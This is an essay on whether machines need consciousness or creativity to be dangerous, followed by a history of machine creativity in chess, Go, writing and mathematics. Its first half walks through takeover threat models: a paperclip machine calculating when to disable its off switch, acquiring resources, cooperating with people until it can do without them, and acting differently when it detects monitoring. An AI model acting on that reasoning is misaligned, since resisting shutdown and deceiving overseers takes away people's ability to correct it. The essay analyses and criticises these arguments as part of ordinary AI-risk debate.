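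Searle thought people might someday build a conscious machine by duplicating what the brain does. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains his comparison with an artificial heart, which pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart doesn't. Searle also distinguished between things that exist whatever we think, such as mountains, and things that depend on our attitudes, such as money, and he put machine computation in the second group.

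Even if he was right about computation, that would offer little protection from dangerous machines. Money depends on our attitudes, but people still go bankrupt. Similarly, a guided missile will still hit its target even if its electronics count as computing only because engineers interpret them that way.

The argument's weakest point is the word "motive". The second premise is plausible if a motive has to be felt, but the fourth is plausible if a motive is whatever makes a system steer towards one result rather than another. If a motive has to be felt in both premises, the conclusion is only that computers won't destroy us out of a felt desire, and they might still destroy us without one.

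Searle came close to conceding that a machine need not be conscious to be dangerous. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him asking who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He thought consciousness mattered only to people who feared a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", because the malice would have to be real. This is a good reply to Musk's comparison of AI to a demon, but not to Bostrom's concern about a machine that is indifferent to people. Searle also granted that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognise, but he overlooked that a well-meaning person's instructions could have results nobody intended.

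Hibbard, a computer scientist, thought Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, but not because they might be malicious.

The other author Searle reviewed, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, wrote an angry letter to The New York Review of Books. The two men nearly agreed about machine minds. Floridi wrote that ordinary devices outperform us in ever more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster". In *Ultraintelligent Machines*, he used the same idea to reassure people, arguing that smart technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding more zeros still gives zero. He may be right if the zero measures understanding, but it can't measure the machines' abilities, which he himself says keep growing.

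### Pinker and the alpha male

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) gave a different reason for staying calm: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought people who expect superintelligent robots to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, history's megalomaniacs were products of natural selection in one species of primate, and engineers don't have to copy them. He found it telling that many prophets of doom never imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

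Pinker can't use Searle's argument, because he thinks motivation is "a kind of feedback and control", which machines can have. He thinks a machine could have goals, but they would be the ones its designers gave it.

The argument that intelligence doesn't make a machine want power works well against the *Terminator* films but less well against Bostrom. He also believes that goals are separate from intelligence, and if they are, intelligence doesn't make a machine care about us either.

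Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* suggest that Pinker may not have read the other side's arguments. This is a little unfair, since his 2015 essay does discuss a system so good at one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it disregards human safety. He replied that engineers would have plenty of time to build in safeguards, as they do with table saws, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". His case therefore depends heavily on an assumption of slow progress that has not held up well.

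Stuart Russell also answered Pinker on safeguards in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He pointed out that a culture of safety consists of people noticing how things might fail and finding ways to prevent it. People who warn about AI are doing the first part. The comparison with table saws is also limited, because an AI system might find ways around its safeguards and a saw can't.

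### Winning without wanting to

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks readers to imagine checking a computer program and finding from its code that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race, just as a chess program carries out a plan to defeat its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious shouldn't change their prediction, because they based it on the code. Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

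In practice nobody can read a modern neural network like that, so learning that one was conscious might give us a clue about how it would behave. But Russell's example still shows that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, which is all he needs to show.

A simple chess program looks ahead through its possible moves and the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent plays well. Suppose a programmer gives it 1 point for winning and none for anything else. If it can look far enough ahead, it will still protect its queen, because it usually wins more often with a queen than without one. It will also give up the queen if that forces checkmate. An opponent might say that the program wants to keep its queen and is setting a trap, although the program may feel nothing.

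The chess program won't stop anyone from unplugging it, though, because it can only make chess moves and has no information about plugs. For the comparison to become frightening, the machine has to know about the world outside the game and be able to act in it.

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew a similar lesson from a program that had learned to play checkers better than its creator. Russell quotes Wiener's warning that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is one "which we really desire". Russell compares the problem to stories in which someone gets three wishes and has to use the third to undo the first two.

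Russell thinks that social media already provide a mild example. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also make them more predictable, for instance by pushing them towards extreme political views. It can do this without knowing or caring how it affects them. The possible consequences he lists, which include the end of NATO, are much more speculative than the mechanism.

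### Almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the general claim behind these examples, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

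Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine might not realise that its goal was silly or wrong. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, he says, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them. His argument relies partly on a narrow definition of intelligence, but a machine that is only good at planning could still be very powerful, whether or not we would call it wise.

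The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing us. Russell answered that the machine may well understand them, but has no reason to do anything about them if its goal doesn't take them into account.

Bostrom's second claim is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. More intelligence, better technology and more resources will usually help too. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He dislikes calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests psychological urges, and he points out that most people fill in their tax returns but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

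### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip machine combines the two claims. Suppose a factory owner tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible over the next ten years. At a million a day, it expects to make 3.65 billion. It also estimates a 10 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off halfway through. It would then lose 1.825 billion paperclips, so the expected loss is 182.5 million. If it can disable the switch in a day, it loses only a million paperclips by doing so, and it will therefore do it.

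The owner could try to prevent this by deducting 200 million paperclips from the machine's score if it tampers with the switch. Tampering would then lower the score by 201 million, more than the average loss of 182.5 million from the risk of a shutdown, so the machine leaves the switch alone. But then it finds a way to make ten million paperclips a day. The average loss from the risk of a shutdown rises to 1.825 billion, while tampering would lower the score by only 210 million, so the machine disables the switch. It has become better at making paperclips, but its goal hasn't changed, and it hasn't become conscious or begun to resent the owner.

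The same reasoning applies to resources. More steel, energy and land mean more paperclips, but people also use these things and might interfere. Bostrom notes that people are themselves physical resources.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not make it as safe as one would expect. A machine that only has to make 32 paperclips could make them, then count them and check that they meet the specifications. It could check again to be slightly more certain, and build more equipment for further checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using more resources has no downside for the machine and it has no other goal, it has no reason to stop.

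Such a machine could also seem friendly for years. If cooperating with people is the best way to get more paperclips, it will cooperate until it would do better without them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that even a completely unconscious system could behave strategically in this way. It would only have to detect when people were monitoring it and adapt its behaviour, and tests have found some behaviour of this kind in real systems.

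The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination, such as the paperclip machine, may still be very unlikely. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. But companies train today's AI systems on huge amounts of human writing and reward them for many different kinds of answers, which may produce something much messier than a single goal.

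It also doesn't prove that the machine would succeed. In the calculation above, the machine could disable the switch with one day's work. If a failed attempt would probably get it shut down at once, it might do better to leave the switch alone. Bostrom's most extreme predictions are about a superintelligence without serious rivals. He says that when several agents have similar powers, grabbing everything may not be worthwhile.

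Intelligent machines don't necessarily have to resist being switched off. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out. If the owner of such a machine reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the machine is doing something wrong, which gives it a reason to let the owner switch it off. It is unclear whether engineers can build a superintelligent machine like this.

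### No hatred and no pity

People who fear AI have also started from the idea that machines feel nothing. They argue that a machine without feelings couldn't hate us, but it couldn't pity us either, so nothing would stop it from harming us.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues, in a passage that the blog Ethical Psychology reposted, that you need to have experienced pain to understand what it means to inflict it. For an algorithm that feels nothing, she says, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number showing how much each one matters. She calls creatures that behave like moral agents but lack sentience "moral zombies", and thinks they can't act for moral reasons.

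Even if she is right, a list of values might restrain a machine quite well, just as a car can brake for pedestrians without pitying them. But people may leave something off the list. A human manager told to maximise paperclip production wouldn't melt down the employees' cars, even if nobody had mentioned cars, because the manager cares about many things besides paperclips, partly out of sympathy. This is the best point in favour of the sympathy argument. But the machine is dangerous because it lacks those other concerns, and it could perhaps have them without feeling anything. Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare.

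Sympathy is also less reliable than the argument assumes. In an essay on the website of the broadcaster GBH, the philosopher Alva Noë describes the fear that a superior machine would rule us "as heartlessly as we have dominated other species". We dominated those species even though we have feelings and can sympathize. Sadists understand pain and enjoy causing it. A conscious machine might pity us or resent us, and we can't tell whether consciousness would make it safer unless we know which is more likely.

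### Where consciousness does matter

Consciousness makes a clearer difference to how bad a machine takeover would be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of economic and technological wonders but with no conscious beings left to enjoy them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". This could happen without a war if unfeeling machines did every job more cheaply than anyone who could feel. Some people might find it a consolation if the machines that replaced us enjoyed their lives, but if the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to benefit. Searle found machines' lack of consciousness reassuring, whereas in Bostrom's scenario it is the reason the future is so bleak.

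If machines are conscious, we also have to consider what we might do to them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that we can wrong a machine that can suffer, for example by using it merely as a tool.

Noë argues that if machines can't have values, giving them ours only means making safe appliances, and that if they can, they are persons and imposing our values on them is a kind of slavery. The first claim makes safety sound too easy, since an appliance that can plan may be very hard to make safe. In the second, Noë overlooks the fact that a new machine has no earlier values for us to override. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, notes that the designers would have to specify its original motivations. Even so, many people would be uneasy about creating conscious beings that were content to serve us.

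A few writers think consciousness affects how likely a catastrophe is. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably non-conscious AI would reduce existential risk. If such a machine knew it felt nothing, it could ask itself why being shut down should matter.

This might work for a machine that wanted to survive for its own sake, but not for the paperclip maximiser, which avoids being switched off because that would mean fewer paperclips. It would also be hard to prove that a machine was not conscious, because scientists don't agree on what makes anything conscious. The paper accepts that alignment and safety problems would remain.

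Its other argument is stronger. In philosophy, a "utility monster" is an imaginary being that gets so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would have to give it everything. A machine that believed it was such a being could conclude that killing all humans was morally right. If its makers had set out to build a consistent utilitarian, this would count as "an actual alignment success". The machine only has to believe that it is conscious for this to happen, so a mistaken belief would be just as dangerous as a correct one.

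What people believe about machines also matters. In *The Hedgehog Review*, Ned O'Gorman agreed with Searle that computers lack any psychological reality but wasn't reassured, because we often behave as though they believe and desire things. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, like Searle, denies that there is a mind in the machine, but he is alarmed because so many people think there is one. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he suggested that AI would probably be less of a threat if it were real than it is "as a fake thing". People accept recommendations about what to read or whom to date without any way of knowing whether they are good. They also overlook the millions of human translators whose unpaid work makes automatic translation possible.

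### Why creativity is different

A lack of creativity in machines would be a much better reason to relax than a lack of consciousness. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use "novel means to attain a goal", so a machine that could produce nothing new would hardly be intelligent in his sense. Russell leaves open whether creativity is essential to intelligence, but lists inventing among the abilities that help us act successfully. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to come up with "extremely clever but counterintuitive plans", possibly using undiscovered physics. A machine without creativity could only try things that people had already thought of and could prepare for.

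The table shows which parts of the risk argument would survive if machines lacked consciousness or creativity.

| What the machine would have to do | Without consciousness | Without creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a badly chosen goal | Possible | Possible |
| Work out that a shutdown would defeat its goal | Possible | Possible, since people have already written about this |
| Get around precautions designed for it | Possible | Only if a known trick works |
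| Design machines better than itself | Possible | Only by copying designs that people already have |

The last row matters most for the singularity because Good's loop needs designs that are both new and better. A machine that couldn't create anything would be limited to the designs people gave it.

The claim that machines aren't creative is reassuring only if it means that they can't find new ways of getting things done. Showing that they can't write great poetry wouldn't be enough. Jefferson's requirement that a sonnet only counts if the machine composed it out of real emotion wouldn't help either. If a burglar finds a new way into a bank, the bank has the same problem whether or not the burglar felt inspired. If creativity requires feeling by definition, then saying that machines aren't creative is just another way of saying that they aren't conscious, and is no more reassuring.

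A machine doesn't need any mysterious ability to come up with a new plan. A chess program can find a move nobody has played before by searching through millions of possibilities, and a machine could also build a new plan from familiar steps. To rule this out, you would have to show that searching and recombining can never produce a plan good enough to beat us, which is a much stronger claim than Lovelace's.

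Uncreative machines can still do a lot of damage, as happened at Knight Capital. They can also carry out people's plans, including terrible ones. But the staff at Knight Capital could stop their program within 45 minutes because it wasn't searching for ways to prevent them. If machines could produce nothing new, most of the dangers would be of this kind, and people could find the fault, switch off the machine and try again.

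## Can machines create, and how has the public answer changed?

Lovelace's claim that machines can't originate anything matters because a machine that could produce nothing new would be much easier to control. Since 1997 the public has watched machines take on chess, Go, poetry, pictures and mathematics. Whether they have created anything depends a good deal on what people mean by "create".

### Three ways to be creative

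In the second edition of *The Creative Mind* (2004), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She divided creativity into three kinds. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poet does in comparing a city to a sleeping animal. They can explore an accepted style or set of rules and find something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. Or they can transform the rules themselves and have ideas that were impossible before, as composers did when they gave up writing in keys and mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

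Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out alone that adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number has been creative in the first sense only. Public arguments about machines nearly always use the second sense, which is a high standard, since most people never prove a new theorem or invent a style.

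The border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a set of rules amounts to exploring the possible sets of rules. A sceptic can therefore describe almost anything a machine transforms as mere exploration by defining the rules more broadly, but the same argument would apply to Schoenberg's music.

### Deep Blue and brute force

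In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5. People now tend to remember the match as a victory for brute force, in which the machine won by checking enormous numbers of positions. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (2008), in *IBM's Chess Players*, examined press coverage of this match and the one Kasparov had won in 1996, and found many reports that fit that memory. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders, told *USA Today* that it could analyse 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the year before. Before the 1996 match, *The Guardian* had told readers to expect 50 to 100 billion positions in the three minutes available for each move, though Hsu's figures imply about 18 billion for that year's machine.

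Several writers called the machine a monster, and on the whole journalists sounded more anxious than pleased. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis think it seemed monstrous because its reasoning was "cold", with no human life behind it. IBM tried to calm people down, and its website for the first match said the event demonstrated "what makes us human beings so different from computers", much as manufacturers in the 1950s had insisted that their machines were not brains.

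But some people who watched the games closely came to the opposite conclusion. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote that the machine had won the second game "Brilliantly. Creatively. Humanly." Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) recounts that Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" when the machine passed up a decisive short-term advantage. He told a reporter that IBM's scientists said it was only calculating, but that it had shown signs of intelligence.

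Kasparov's team asked to see printouts of the machine's workings. IBM refused during the match, and newspapers began to report allegations of cheating. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis reconstruct two explanations, neither of which allows that the machine had found something creative by itself. Either chess was only calculation after all and Kasparov was doomed, or a person had helped the machine, because its moves were too human.

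Kasparov's faith in the machine's calculations also seems to have lost him the match. He resigned the second game when he could have forced a draw, apparently because he assumed that a machine able to look so far ahead would not have missed it. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

At least one move that Kasparov took as a sign of intelligence was caused by a bug. Distillations, a magazine of the Science History Institute, reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained the move long after IBM had retired the machine. The program had failed to work out the best move, and a safeguard made it play something anyway. The move surprised a world champion, which Turing had suggested was a way for machines to show originality, but it was an accident.

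Deep Blue explored, in Boden's terms, by searching among legal moves for good ones. The grandmaster Nick De Firmian helped by setting its opening moves for both of its victories. Two years later, he wrote that imagination and strategic thinking would "always" be human strengths.

### Move 37

Go has far more possible positions than chess, so a machine can't play it well by trying to check them all. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, built its program AlphaGo around neural networks, which learn from examples. One network learned from records of human games which moves a strong player would consider, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo then looked ahead mainly along the moves that seemed promising, and examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

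In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. People in China followed the match intensely, and it reached the front page of *The New York Times* (Curran, Sun and Hong, 2020). The most famous move was the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts thought it would achieve little so early in the game. AlphaGo's own network had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion, called the move beautiful. Lee said in a documentary about the match that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities until he saw this move, and that "surely, AlphaGo is creative".

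DeepMind encouraged this view. Goode quotes its head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that professional Go players often explain a move by saying it felt right. Goode also quotes its lead programmer, David Silver, who called the program's abilities "akin to human imagination". In October 2017, when a new version taught itself Go without any human examples, *The Guardian* put "It's able to create knowledge itself" in a headline.

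*Deep new* (Bory, 2019), the one study that directly compares the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, draws on newspapers, specialist magazines, live broadcasts, biographies and documentaries. It found that IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle against humanity. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent, unlike a human, and something people could work with, and it was this coverage that spoke of beauty and trust. This suggests a more complicated change than one from calculator to artist. Deep Blue seemed alarming partly because it played like a person, while people admired AlphaGo's most famous move because no person would have played it.

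Bory was studying how companies use such contests to promote their products, and he doesn't count how many articles took each view. Still, his account fits Krauthammer's column and Kasparov's remarks better than the simpler one does. People probably came to remember 1997 mainly for the phrase "brute force" because they later needed a contrast with AlphaGo.

Infostory applies the phrase "brute force" to both machines. This is partly fair, since AlphaGo also relied on search and a great deal of computing power. But if any search guided by learned judgement counts as brute force, so does much of what a human player does.

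Move 37 can count as exploration or transformation, depending on which rules one means. It was legal, so it was exploration under the rules of Go. It was closer to transformation when measured against what professionals believed about good play, because players changed those beliefs. Minocher (2024), who studied how the Go community has responded to AI, quotes the view that its next task is to find "new narratives for winning plans" based on what the programs produce. In chess, too, one player in ChessBase's *Machine creativity* describes having to learn that many moves that had looked ugly were very strong. In both games, people turned the machines' moves into new principles.

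In the fourth game, the only one he won, Lee also played a move that a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing, according to AlphaGo's network.

### Parrots and choices

In 2022 image generators and then ChatGPT let anyone with an internet connection test machine creativity. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, had already called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together bits of language from their training data according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

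The parrot is a good image for a program that doesn't understand what it says, but it wrongly suggests that the program can't say anything new. Real parrots repeat whole phrases, while a program that stitches words together by probability will constantly produce sentences nobody has written before. If Bender and her colleagues are right, those sentences mean nothing to the program, but they could still be new and useful to a reader. Combining familiar things in unfamiliar ways is the first of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

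The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", published in *The New Yorker* in August 2024, that art results from making many choices. A writer makes about 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, whereas somebody who types a 100-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other writers have made, which gives bland results, or by imitating one writer's style, which gives derivative ones.

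Chiang seems right about the person typing the prompt. Somebody who asks for "a sad story about a lighthouse" has hardly written the story. He admitted an exception in the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to end up with 20 for an exhibition. Miller clearly made a lot of choices.

His point about the program is weaker because it assumes that the program can fill in only by averaging or imitating. AlphaGo also began by learning from human games, and its move 37 was not an average of them. A language model may not do as well, since a story has no final score to learn from, but researchers can check whether its stories are bland. Chiang also objected that a program has no intention to communicate anything, which researchers can't check in this way. That objection is close to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written out of real emotion, with intention in place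 of feeling.

### Measured against people

In one common test of creativity, people name ten nouns that are as unlike one another as possible. Software scores how far apart the meanings are, so "cat, dog, mouse" scores low. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared several models with 100,000 people on this test. The best models scored higher than the average person, but the higher-scoring half of the people had a higher average than any model.

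The test measures only one part of creativity, because a list of unrelated nouns isn't valuable to anybody. Other studies have used tasks such as writing stories and coming up with business ideas. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found no significant difference between AI and people working alone. People who used AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than people who didn't, but their ideas were much more alike, with diversity lower by 0.86 standard deviations. Chiang's worry about averages may therefore apply more to the combined work of many people using the same program than to any single answer it gives.

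*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well AI models and writers with graduate training could imitate the literary styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared passages of up to 450 words without knowing which were written by AI. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 1.87, meaning the experts now tended to prefer the AI versions.

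This is an impressive exploration of somebody else's style, and it undermines the idea that machine prose has to be bland. It doesn't show that a model could have invented the style. The human writers were also imitating, which may not be what they do best.

Research ideas are a harder test, because people can find out whether they work. In an earlier study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, on both novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's lead disappeared.

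Reviewers had apparently mistaken some ideas that merely sounded original for good ones. Most studies of creativity may have the same problem, because they stop at the stage where ideas only have to sound original. But all of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so they are a poor guide to the limits of the best models.

### The same work under another name

People's opinions of a work also depend on who they think made it. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) report six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued pictures less when a label attributed them to AI, even if they could not tell AI pictures from human ones, and even if the label said that a person had collaborated. They also thought the human artist more creative when pictures labelled as human-made appeared next to ones labelled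 as AI-made.

Porter and Machery (2024) found the same with poetry in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They showed 1,634 people poems by ten famous English-language poets along with imitations by ChatGPT. The participants guessed correctly whether a person or a machine had written a poem only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Readers who believed a machine had written a poem gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 than readers who believed a person had, whoever the real author was. Those who knew nothing about the authors generally preferred the machine's poems.

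Porter and Machery suspect that the AI poems did well because they were easier to understand. Their readers were not experts, and someone who prefers an imitation of Emily Dickinson on first reading might change their mind after rereading both poets. The study is therefore better evidence about casual readers' preferences than about whether ChatGPT is a better poet than Dickinson.

It is a mistake to rate a poem's rhythm lower because the poem is labelled as machine-made, since the rhythm is the same whoever wrote it. But people also read poems to find out what somebody felt, and they pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy. They can reasonably care less about a love poem if nobody was in love. Their disappointment is not evidence that the machine can't write, though, and only comparisons without labels can test whether it can.

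### The theorems of 2026

Mathematics has two advantages over art as a test of machine creativity. A proof is either correct or not, and many famous problems were open for decades before AI could have influenced which ones were chosen. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used AI to reach closely related results: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." He meant that a mathematician working with a language model could now do such work in a month.

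Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further ideas, since people value it more for what they learn in solving it than for any practical use (Tao, 2026). When Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published their own AI-assisted results about related equations, Tao called them a remarkable achievement. Their work was exploration in a direction that people had chosen because, as Tao explained, it extended an approach that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed.

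On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Earlier in the year, after an AI result on a related question, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the earlier result, but it was reassuring only until the November announcement.

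The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for hidden assumptions. He then ran a second, independently written checking program on the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and it found no errors.

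Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a key suggestion towards the end. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, on a very early reading, the proof seems to use the full power of two large areas of modern mathematics. If so, its main achievement is combining them on a scale that no person had managed.

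It is too early to be sure, because nobody yet understands the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still assumes thirteen of the main steps.

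The headlines disagreed about who deserved the credit. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited the machine, while Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited the worker, "with the help of AI". TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) added that the proof was "unreadable to humans". In 1997 people had asked whether the machine was really thinking, but by 2026 they mostly asked who had done the work and whether anybody could follow it.

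Two other results leave less room for doubt about where the ideas came from. On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it doesn't rely on chance. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), while they verified, simplified and clarified them. Researchers seldom give up credit for their best work, so their statement is good evidence that the main ideas came from the AI.

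On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space without stretching distances beyond some fixed factor. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every such rule must keep the points of some smaller, flat part of the space within that part. An internal Claude model constructed a rule that does not, so the answer is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and that three separate checking programs accepted it. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

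### Why the same model can look unoriginal

In the same month as the spanning-tree paper, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reached a much less flattering conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

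GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, so the contrast can't come from comparing a weak model with a strong one. The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. A proof can be checked, so a model can make many attempts and throw away the ones that fail. Nobody has a program that checks whether a research question is worth asking or which of ten findings matters most. On such tasks, a model that is bad at judging its own work will stop at the first answer that looks acceptable.

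Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction after the Riemann proof. In a passage quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this includes improving AI. The second claim is less certain than the first, because only part of AI research can be tested this way. People can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but deciding which methods deserve an expensive experiment takes judgement.

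Epoch AI's study is limited because it covers one organisation's tasks and the graders work there. "Reusing existing ideas" also describes much competent human research. But the result fits what Si and colleagues found when people spent 100 hours on each idea, and it suggests that models are better at finding answers than at choosing questions.

### Moving the line

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it didn't, just as flying doesn't require flapping wings.

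People have done this so often that the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. A cartoon in Kurzweil's 1999 book, which Bloomfield and Vurdubakis describe, shows a worried man who has been pinning up claims about what only humans can do. Many have fallen to the floor, including "only humans can prove important theorems". Psychologists have since found in experiments that reading about AI's advances changes which traits people consider essential to being human.

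Hofstadter's change of mind was reasonable, even if the man in the cartoon is easy to laugh at. He had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence, and he expected any machine that could beat Kasparov to be able to discuss poetry as well. Deep Blue couldn't discuss anything, which showed him that chess was a bad test, and it would have been silly to keep using it. Someone who had only said that no machine would ever play great chess could not make the same excuse, because that prediction was wrong.

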